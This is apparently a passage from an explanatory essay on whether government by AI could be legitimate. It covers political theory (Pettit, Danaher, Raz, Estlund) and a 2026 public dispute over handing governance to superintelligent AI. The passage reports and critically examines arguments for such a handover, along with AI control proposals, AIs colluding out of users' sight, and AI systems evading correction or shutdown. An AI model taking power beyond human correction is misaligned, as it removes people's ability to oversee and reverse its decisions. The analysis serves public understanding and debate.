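Human elections may lose this advantage. Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* warns that targeted online messages threaten political equality, because some people can afford to use them and know how to resist them, while others are vulnerable. Counting ballots equally does less to make people political equals if a few can influence how everyone else votes.

### The kind master

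The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's life. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes every day, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Rost argues that, on this view, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who could not effectively challenge it. Pettit accepts coercion by a state if its citizens share control over it equally.

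Under Pettit's definition, people would not be free if a superintelligence could take over whenever it chose, because they would already be at its mercy, even if parliament still made every law. Refusing to let it govern would not change this, so they would need to control it or prevent anyone from building it.

Pettit's objection would not apply to an AI if engineers made it unable to interfere arbitrarily, whatever its goals. But nobody has demonstrated such limits for a system far more capable than its makers.

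### Decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. By "algocracy" he means government that relies on algorithms to organise information and shape decisions, whether or not officials remain in charge. His objection applies even to systems well short of superintelligence.

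Danaher's model is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. This is efficient, and the workers understand its purpose, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments will end up in the same position by adopting useful systems one at a time. He doesn't think citizens need to understand every detail. But if software selects people for tax audits, he thinks citizens should know that it looks for tax evaders and be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses.

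He does not recommend simply refusing to use algorithms, since they may catch more evasion and could be less biased than officials. But the remedies he considers have problems of their own:

- **Human review:** most citizens would have to rely on experts to explain the system, which replaces rule by algorithms with rule by experts.
- **Enhanced human intelligence:** modest improvements would not let people follow processes far beyond any human mind.
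- **Recording what officials do:** citizens would gain more data but no better understanding of it.
- **Personal AI assistants:** in chess teams that paired a person with a computer, strong players could do worse because they second-guessed the machine, so people might simply learn to defer.

Danaher thinks the best hope is to combine the first two approaches. A law would limit governments to systems that experts can review, and enhancement would bring more citizens up to the experts' level. He doubts that the technology will arrive in time.

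The weak point in Danaher's argument is his first premise. Few voters could explain how their central bank sets interest rates, so a strict standard of understanding would make existing governments illegitimate too. Danaher calls this reliance on experts a compromise that we should overcome if we can. A weaker standard would require only that someone independent of the government be able to check its reasons. This would allow central banks and still rule out an AI that no human could check.

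Opacity can also damage legitimacy in the descriptive sense. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without understandable reasons look arbitrary even when correct, which weakens people's belief in the government's right to make them.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, points out that algorithms already govern much of social life through search engines, marketplaces and social media, which determine what people see and whom they meet. He thinks this power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. If a social network hides false medical advice, for example, its aim may be good, but users could still object that the rules are secret or that nobody gave the company this job. A wise AI ruler would serve justified ends, but its wisdom would not help establish its authority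 to rule.

### Rost's six tests

Rost considers a superintelligence with a limited role, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, must renew its mandate regularly, and may suspend or dissolve it. Rost also assumes it tries to do its job. He then applies six tests, trying each first on an existing institution.

| Test | Existing institution | Result there | Result for the superintelligence | Possible repair |
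|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens accept its right to decide? | Court using a risk-scoring program | Partly fails | Fails | Needs new political theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Largely pass | Depends on technical progress | Tools for reading its reasoning |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Passed for a time | Depends on technical progress | Limits it cannot evade |
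| Non-domination: can people effectively challenge it? | European Commission | Some domination remains | Fails | Needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it leave to others what they can do? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Weak, because only advisory | Fails | Independent review of its mandate |
| Resilience: can government survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Improved, but limited | Fails | Several AIs that check one another |

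Central banks do well because their overseers can judge them. The banks publish minutes and testify to legislatures, and governments can replace their leaders. If a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor or look at the inflation figures. With a superintelligence, all of these checks would require overseers to evaluate a system far more intelligent than they are, so the checks would tend to fail together.

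The court case concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, as long as it came with warnings about its limits and did not determine the sentence. The program's maker kept its method secret. Rost calls this opacity, which disclosure or better tools could fix. He distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people could see every step of the reasoning and still not follow it.

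A critic could say that a ruler that is by definition beyond human understanding was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that they are not biased against every institution, but they could still be unfair to machines.

Rost's verdict on legitimacy has another difficulty, which is that people can sometimes check an answer even if they can't follow how a system found it. Most people would struggle to find the factors of 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. An AI might likewise use methods nobody understands to find a cheaper way to run hospitals, then present a plan that accountants can check line by line. It could not do this for every decision, because some depend on claims that can't be checked quickly, such as a claim that a tax cut will raise wages in thirty years.

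### An AI that sets the national budget

Suppose a country lets an AI set its taxes and divide the revenue among ministries, and after ten years the country is richer and its public services are better. None of the three philosophers below wrote about this case, but their theories imply fairly clear answers about whether the arrangement is legitimate.

For Raz, the AI has authority if people do better by paying what it sets than by deciding for themselves how much to contribute, and if they can tell this. His test compares obeying with acting alone, so it doesn't automatically favour the wisest ruler. A mediocre parliament could also pass, because a common budget that people follow is more useful than millions of separate ones. A brilliant AI whose budgets everyone ignored would probably fail, since it could not coordinate anyone. The independence condition might also reserve some choices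 for citizens, such as how much to sacrifice for future generations.

On Estlund's view, the AI's legitimacy would depend on how it got its power. Good results alone would not justify that power, because reasonable people could distrust the way its makers trained it or measured its success. But if an elected parliament had delegated the task, the AI's authority could come from the vote. On Pettit's theory, legitimacy depends instead on who could stop the AI. If parliament kept the legal right to reject the AI's budget but no longer had anyone able to write another, the AI would dominate the country even if every budget were excellent.

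| Version of the budget AI | Raz | Estlund | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament appointed it and could replace it tomorrow; results are excellent | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Parliament appointed it, but nobody else can now write a budget; results are excellent | Legitimate while people can check the results | Doubtful, because later voters have no real choice | Illegitimate |
| A company imposed it; results are excellent and easy to check | Legitimate by his main tests | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
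| Parliament appointed it and can replace it, but people would do more good spending the money themselves | Illegitimate | Probably legitimate if it still does better than chance | Legitimate |

The second row is the case where the theories are most likely to disagree in practice, because a country could move there from the first row without passing a law. Treasury officials would retire, and the government would see no reason to train replacements. Pettit's test would detect this change even while the budgets stayed good, but Raz's would not. That is a reason to prefer Pettit's test as a warning, even for people who care mainly about results.

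The case in the third row is harder for Pettit and Estlund. If the alternative were a corrupt ministry whose budgets left children hungry, many people would accept the company's AI and think it perverse to switch it off. They could accept it without granting it a right to rule. A government may be justified in keeping a useful usurper while working to bring it under control.

### Free consent, and consent for ever

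If every adult freely agreed to obey the AI, their consent would seem to answer Estlund's question. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody is born under another person's command, so political authority must come from consent. But he also wrote that people cannot give a ruler the power to destroy, enslave, or deliberately impoverish them.

Real consent would be much less complete. If 60 percent voted for the AI in a referendum, the other 40 percent would have agreed at most to holding the vote, and someone would have to explain why the result bound them. Fifty years later, no citizen under 68 would have been old enough to take part. The vote might not have been free if the AI, or its owners, had used superhuman powers of persuasion to win it.

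Locke argued that later generations consent tacitly, by staying in the country and accepting its benefits. David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship has agreed to obey the captain because he doesn't jump into the sea. The comparison would fit even better if an AI ran the banks and the food supply, since people who refused to deal with it could go hungry.

Consent that people cannot withdraw is weaker still. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force, because it uses freedom to abolish freedom. On Pettit's view, people who volunteer to be ruled are dominated once they can no longer reverse the choice. On Raz's view, an AI that stopped serving people well would lose its authority even if they had promised to obey it forever. Rost considers the theory that the state is a trustee for its people the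 most favorable to AI rule, because it does not require people to choose their ruler, but even this theory requires that they be able to end the arrangement.

The best argument for irrevocable consent is that people sometimes have good reason to limit their own future choices. Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and constitutions make some rights hard to repeal. A country might make its handover to a good AI permanent for fear that a demagogue would shut the AI down. But the sailors untied Ulysses once the danger had passed, and people can read a constitution's rules before committing to them. A permanent handover would bind people and their descendants to whatever the AI later decided.

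Irrevocable consent could therefore give people who voted for the AI a reason not to complain about decisions they foresaw, but it could not give the AI a lasting right to rule. To keep consent revocable in practice, a country would always need enough people who could govern without the AI. In the budget case, a human treasury could draft a rival budget every year, and parliament could occasionally adopt it to prove that it still could, although this would make the country somewhat poorer in those years.

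## The dispute over handing government to AI by choice

In autumn 2026, AI executives, essayists and journalists argued publicly about a handover, the deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI. Critics popularised the term "handoverism" for the belief that people should make this transfer or inevitably will. The idea is more than twenty years old and began partly as an attempt to stop a few programmers from deciding everyone's future.

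### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He assumed that nobody could overrule a superintelligence, so its first goal would matter enormously. If programmers gave it their own morality, they might make their moral mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky instead wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

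In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's real wish, or "volition", is for box B. The AI would work out in the same way what everyone would want after much more learning and reflection, and would act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky thought it should take less agreement to stop the AI from acting than to make it act. The arrangement might also be temporary, since the AI could find that people would want to replace it.

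Nobody would vote under this scheme. The AI would act on its prediction of what people would choose if they were better informed, and no election could test that prediction, because those better-informed people would never exist. The order in which people learned things might also matter. Someone who read Marx before Hayek might end up with different politics than if they had read Hayek first, and the AI would have to decide which version of that person to follow.

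Yudkowsky soon considered the proposal outdated, and he now opposes building superintelligence. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that nobody knows how to give such a machine the goals its makers intend.

### Scott Alexander's five models

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose essays are widely read in Silicon Valley, defended handover in October 2026 in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to combine. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense, and almost everyone in AI safety disagrees with them. Handoverists put human interests first but think putting aligned AI in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds the second view plausible.

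Alexander treats the state as a service provider whose work people may automate if machines do it better. This comparison leaves out the monopoly on force that Weber thought distinguished the state. People can switch banks if they dislike an automated one, but they can't switch police forces.

He describes five models. In the mildest, "Kemalist AI", people govern themselves while an AI guards the constitution. The name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. The next three are "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". Philosophers use the last term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. In the fifth model, "God", a superintelligence rules outright. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander's suggestion that people satisfied that a godlike AI was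 fully aligned could just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Turkey's history suggests that even the mildest model would give away a lot of power. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and both coups led to a new constitution drafted under military rule. A guardian that can remove a government for breaking the rules also decides what the rules mean, and it may rewrite them. Elected politicians eventually brought the Turkish army under control, but they might not be able to control a superintelligence.

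Teslo found few concrete accounts of how a handover would work. The most concrete, in her view, is *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent people in AI safety. Any such plan has to deal with two changes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished in March 2026. In a "trust handoff", people come to depend on AI systems not to use their power against them. In a "decision handoff", the systems make decisions on their own. The first could happen without the second if, for example, AI ran a country's army and could seize power at any time, but a parliament still wrote every law.

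### The case against handover

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October attacking what he called the "silent consensus", the AI industry's belief that machines will take increasing control of companies and governments. He said that people in the industry agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November, noting that the views were not necessarily OpenAI's.

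Ball argued that believers in the consensus had overestimated how fast AI would displace people. He thought that if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. But he conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned.

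Ball (2026) had set out an alternative in August. *Introducing Intelligence Age* argues that human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", even if they have to change in ways that seem alien today. Ball wants individuals to keep their autonomy even at some cost to security and economic growth. He also wants any AI action that could seriously harm bystanders to be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. These principles leave room for conversion, because a parliament could change almost beyond recognition as long as people still ran it.

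Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. A man building AI at a leading company had told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would consent. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the companies hold some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core jobs inside them. The estimate is rough because it is based on her conversations with people in the field, not a survey.

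Jack Despain Zhou, an essayist who had argued with Yudkowsky for weeks, rejects the goal as well as the method in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). He denies that anyone has a coherent extrapolated volition to hand over, and describes each person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills. He thinks conflict among them is often productive and that a permanent peace would create permanent losers who would be right to reject it, and he writes that he himself does not consent.

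Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this, since the AI would not act where people's wishes conflicted. If Zhou is right, their wishes would conflict almost everywhere, so the AI would have to either do very little or take sides. But Zhou's point about permanent losers goes too far, because constitutions that abolished slavery also ended a conflict permanently, and slaveholders had no right to reopen it.

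The last major statement of the autumn came from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman said on 18 November that they both thought giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

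In a passage that Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the two men argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits they propose could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

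Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because the rule about safeguards could stop a developer if someone independent enforced it. But a limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it. As Downes notes, the statement refers to perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity usually accompanies greater ability, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether a system could persuade a parliament to give up its powers.

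### The argument about Anthropic

The news site Axios brought the dispute to a wider public on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

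| Date | What Amodei said | Bearing on government |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | In one possible future economy, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people | Close, since governments also distribute resources |
| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research projects and give people orders | Little, since it concerns laboratories |
| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Depends on which cases he meant |
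| February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies use them first | Indirect, since rulers would need fewer soldiers' consent |

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he compared AI rule with autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. Axios stood by its report.

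Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning because they praised human control while selling similar products. His own position is close to theirs, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not say exactly where the line should be.

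"Free will" was a misleading term for what Axios had reported, since people living under a dictator still have free will but no say in government. The article's main claim was that Anthropic staff would give AI "some decision-making power". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that anyone who uses a coding agent already does that.

Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was the 2023 slide, and Mowshowitz doubted that it had been through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one such leader, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". However,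 Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the consensus that Ball describes.

Mowshowitz and Williams are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's work could lead to government by AI even if Amodei has never publicly supported it. His private beliefs matter less than whether his distinction would work in practice.

The distinction between AI performing tasks and AI governing would be hard to apply because governing consists largely of tasks. A ministry assesses claims, awards contracts and drafts regulations. AI could take over each of these from start to finish, and nobody could say when it began to govern. A better test, as with the AI that sets a national budget, is to count an AI as governing, whatever its official title, once people can no longer take the task back.

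In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) makes a different objection, that Amodei appeals to democracy while building machines to replace people, even though nobody voted for that. The objection applies equally to OpenAI.

### Whether it is irrational to refuse a better decision-maker

Some supporters of handing government to AI compare governing to driving. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same reasoning, once AI is better than people at preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical for people to insist on deciding for themselves.

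There is good evidence that self-driving cars can be safer than human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, estimated in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. But a passenger still chooses the destination, and everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, whereas voters often disagree about what their government should try to achieve.

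Cars also make millions of separate trips, so their makers can measure rare failures, but a country has only one government at a time. If an AI ruler had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a national catastrophe, it would have a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, but a 63 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe over a century.

Supporters can answer that human governments also risk catastrophe, and that refusing better decisions leads to deaths. These are good reasons to use AI for many tasks, including some that ministers now do. They are weaker reasons to give up the power to overrule AI, because giving it up would help only if people were usually wrong when they used it.

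Human overseers might cause more mistakes than they prevent. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 10 are bad, and overseers reverse 20 decisions, of which only 5 are bad. The country ends up with 20 mistakes instead of 10, because the overseers missed 5 bad decisions and reversed 15 good ones. The power to overrule would still be worth keeping if the 5 mistakes it prevented were much worse than the 15 it caused, for example if one of the 5 would have abolished elections. Overseers could also overrule the AI less often as they learned where it was reliable. Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

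### Whether competition makes handover inevitable

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that it is easy to oppose handover in principle. In practice, he says, betting on AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades, so organisations give more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original purpose. A government that required human approval for every decision might similarly fall behind one that did not.

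A simple game shows how this could happen even if nobody wanted it. Two rival countries each decide whether to keep requiring human approval for military decisions. The table gives invented scores for one country, and the other's scores follow the same pattern.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human approval | 10 | 4 |
| Drop it | 12 | 6 |

Each country scores higher by dropping human approval, whatever the other does, so both drop it and score 6 instead of the 10 they would get if both kept it. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 3 for dropping human approval, the bottom row would become 9 and 3, and both countries would do better by keeping it. Competition therefore makes handover inevitable only if countries cannot detect and punish violations.

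Rivals have made one agreement of this kind, though without penalties. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, and neither can easily verify that the other is complying. It is much harder for inspectors to tell whether a general considers an AI's recommendation or approves it automatically than to count missiles.

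The same difficulty arises inside AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated. These reports would give governments some of the information they would need to enforce a limit, though the reports alone would not slow any company down.

Competition also puts much more pressure on defence than on domestic matters such as schools or inheritance tax, and a company might automate every job and still have human owners who could replace the system. So Ball's concession about autonomous companies, though important, does not show that competition would remove people from every decision.

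Believing that a handover to AI is inevitable may make it more likely, because people who see no alternative have little reason to negotiate one. Teslo told a reporter that some people in the industry wanted an external force to stop them because they felt they could not stop on their own. If so, the outcome they consider inevitable depends on governments doing nothing.

### Whether human control could last

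Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handover but thinks its other opponents have no workable alternative, writing in *AI #197* that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." He thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or so unstable that it would collapse, except not building superintelligence.

One proposal Mowshowitz considers comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. Barak wants people to use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present course people would quickly lose control. His proposal needs a cap on the speed of progress, and by Mowshowitz's account, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

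Another approach is to spread power among many people and systems. Ball wants a balance of power in which no single actor dominates, but not maximal decentralisation, and Parekh expects billions of AI systems to work for eight billion people. This could prevent a single AI from taking over, but it would not necessarily keep people in charge, because the systems might find it quicker to make agreements with each other than to consult their users. People would then gradually lose power, even if every system had a different owner.

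Altman and Brockman's proposal avoids some of these difficulties by limiting AI to what people can still control. It is close to Mowshowitz's exception, since a strict enough limit would mean not building superintelligence. Mowshowitz praised their statement. However, the limit would not protect anyone for long if even one major developer ignored it.

His challenge is a good argument against assuming that human control will last, but a poor argument for handover. People don't know enough to be sure that an AI will behave well while they can still correct it, and to hand over power permanently, they would also need to know that it will behave well once they can't. Handover might not bring stability either. If the United States and China each appointed an AI ruler, the two rulers could keep racing to build better weapons and more capable successors.

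### Whether people could take power back

Many people would be more willing to try AI government if they could reverse the decision. How sure they should be before trying it depends heavily on whether they can. Let H be the value of continuing with human government, G the value of good AI government and B the value of the outcome if the AI turns out to be bad. Handover has the higher expected value if the probability that the AI is good is greater than

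(H − B) ÷ (G − B)

Suppose H is 50 and G is 100. The required probability then depends on what a bad outcome would be like.

| If the AI turns out to be bad | B | Required probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| People take power back after a few bad years | 45 | 9% |
| People are stuck with a poor government | 0 | 50% |
| The result is permanent tyranny or extinction | −1,000 | 95% |

Someone can fear superintelligence and still favour handover if they think continued human control would probably end in disaster because someone else would build a hostile AI. In the formula, H might then be −500 instead of 50, and the required probability in the bottom row would fall from 95 to 45 percent. The man who told Teslo that AI rule was better than everyone dying reasoned in much this way. His conclusion holds only if there is no third option, such as an enforced limit.

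A law could require a vote every ten years on whether to keep the AI, but voters could not restore human government if nobody remembered how to govern. Suppose 100 treasury officials have written a budget without AI, 5 percent of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements never learn how. After 14 years 49 would be left, and after 30 years 21. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics.

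Studies of other professions suggest that skills do decay, though unevenly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-eye skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position and recognising instrument failures. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

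Governing probably depends more on thinking skills, like keeping track of a plane's position, than on manual skills, like holding it steady. Ministers who only review an AI's proposals would practise judging solutions, but not coming up with them or carrying them out under pressure. Their judgment might fade as well, because people learn to judge difficult work partly by doing it. The loss could go unnoticed for years, since a minister can sound competent while approving good advice.

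Skill decay alone does not make handover irreversible. People could relearn how to govern from records or with help from a cooperative AI, and several colonies built new civil services after independence. They would have much less chance if the AI was hostile, which is when they would most need to take power back. To keep skills from decaying, a government could run some towns or departments without AI for part of each year, much as airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Residents would get worse services during the exercise, and the better the AI performed, the harder it would be to persuade them that the practice was worthwhile.
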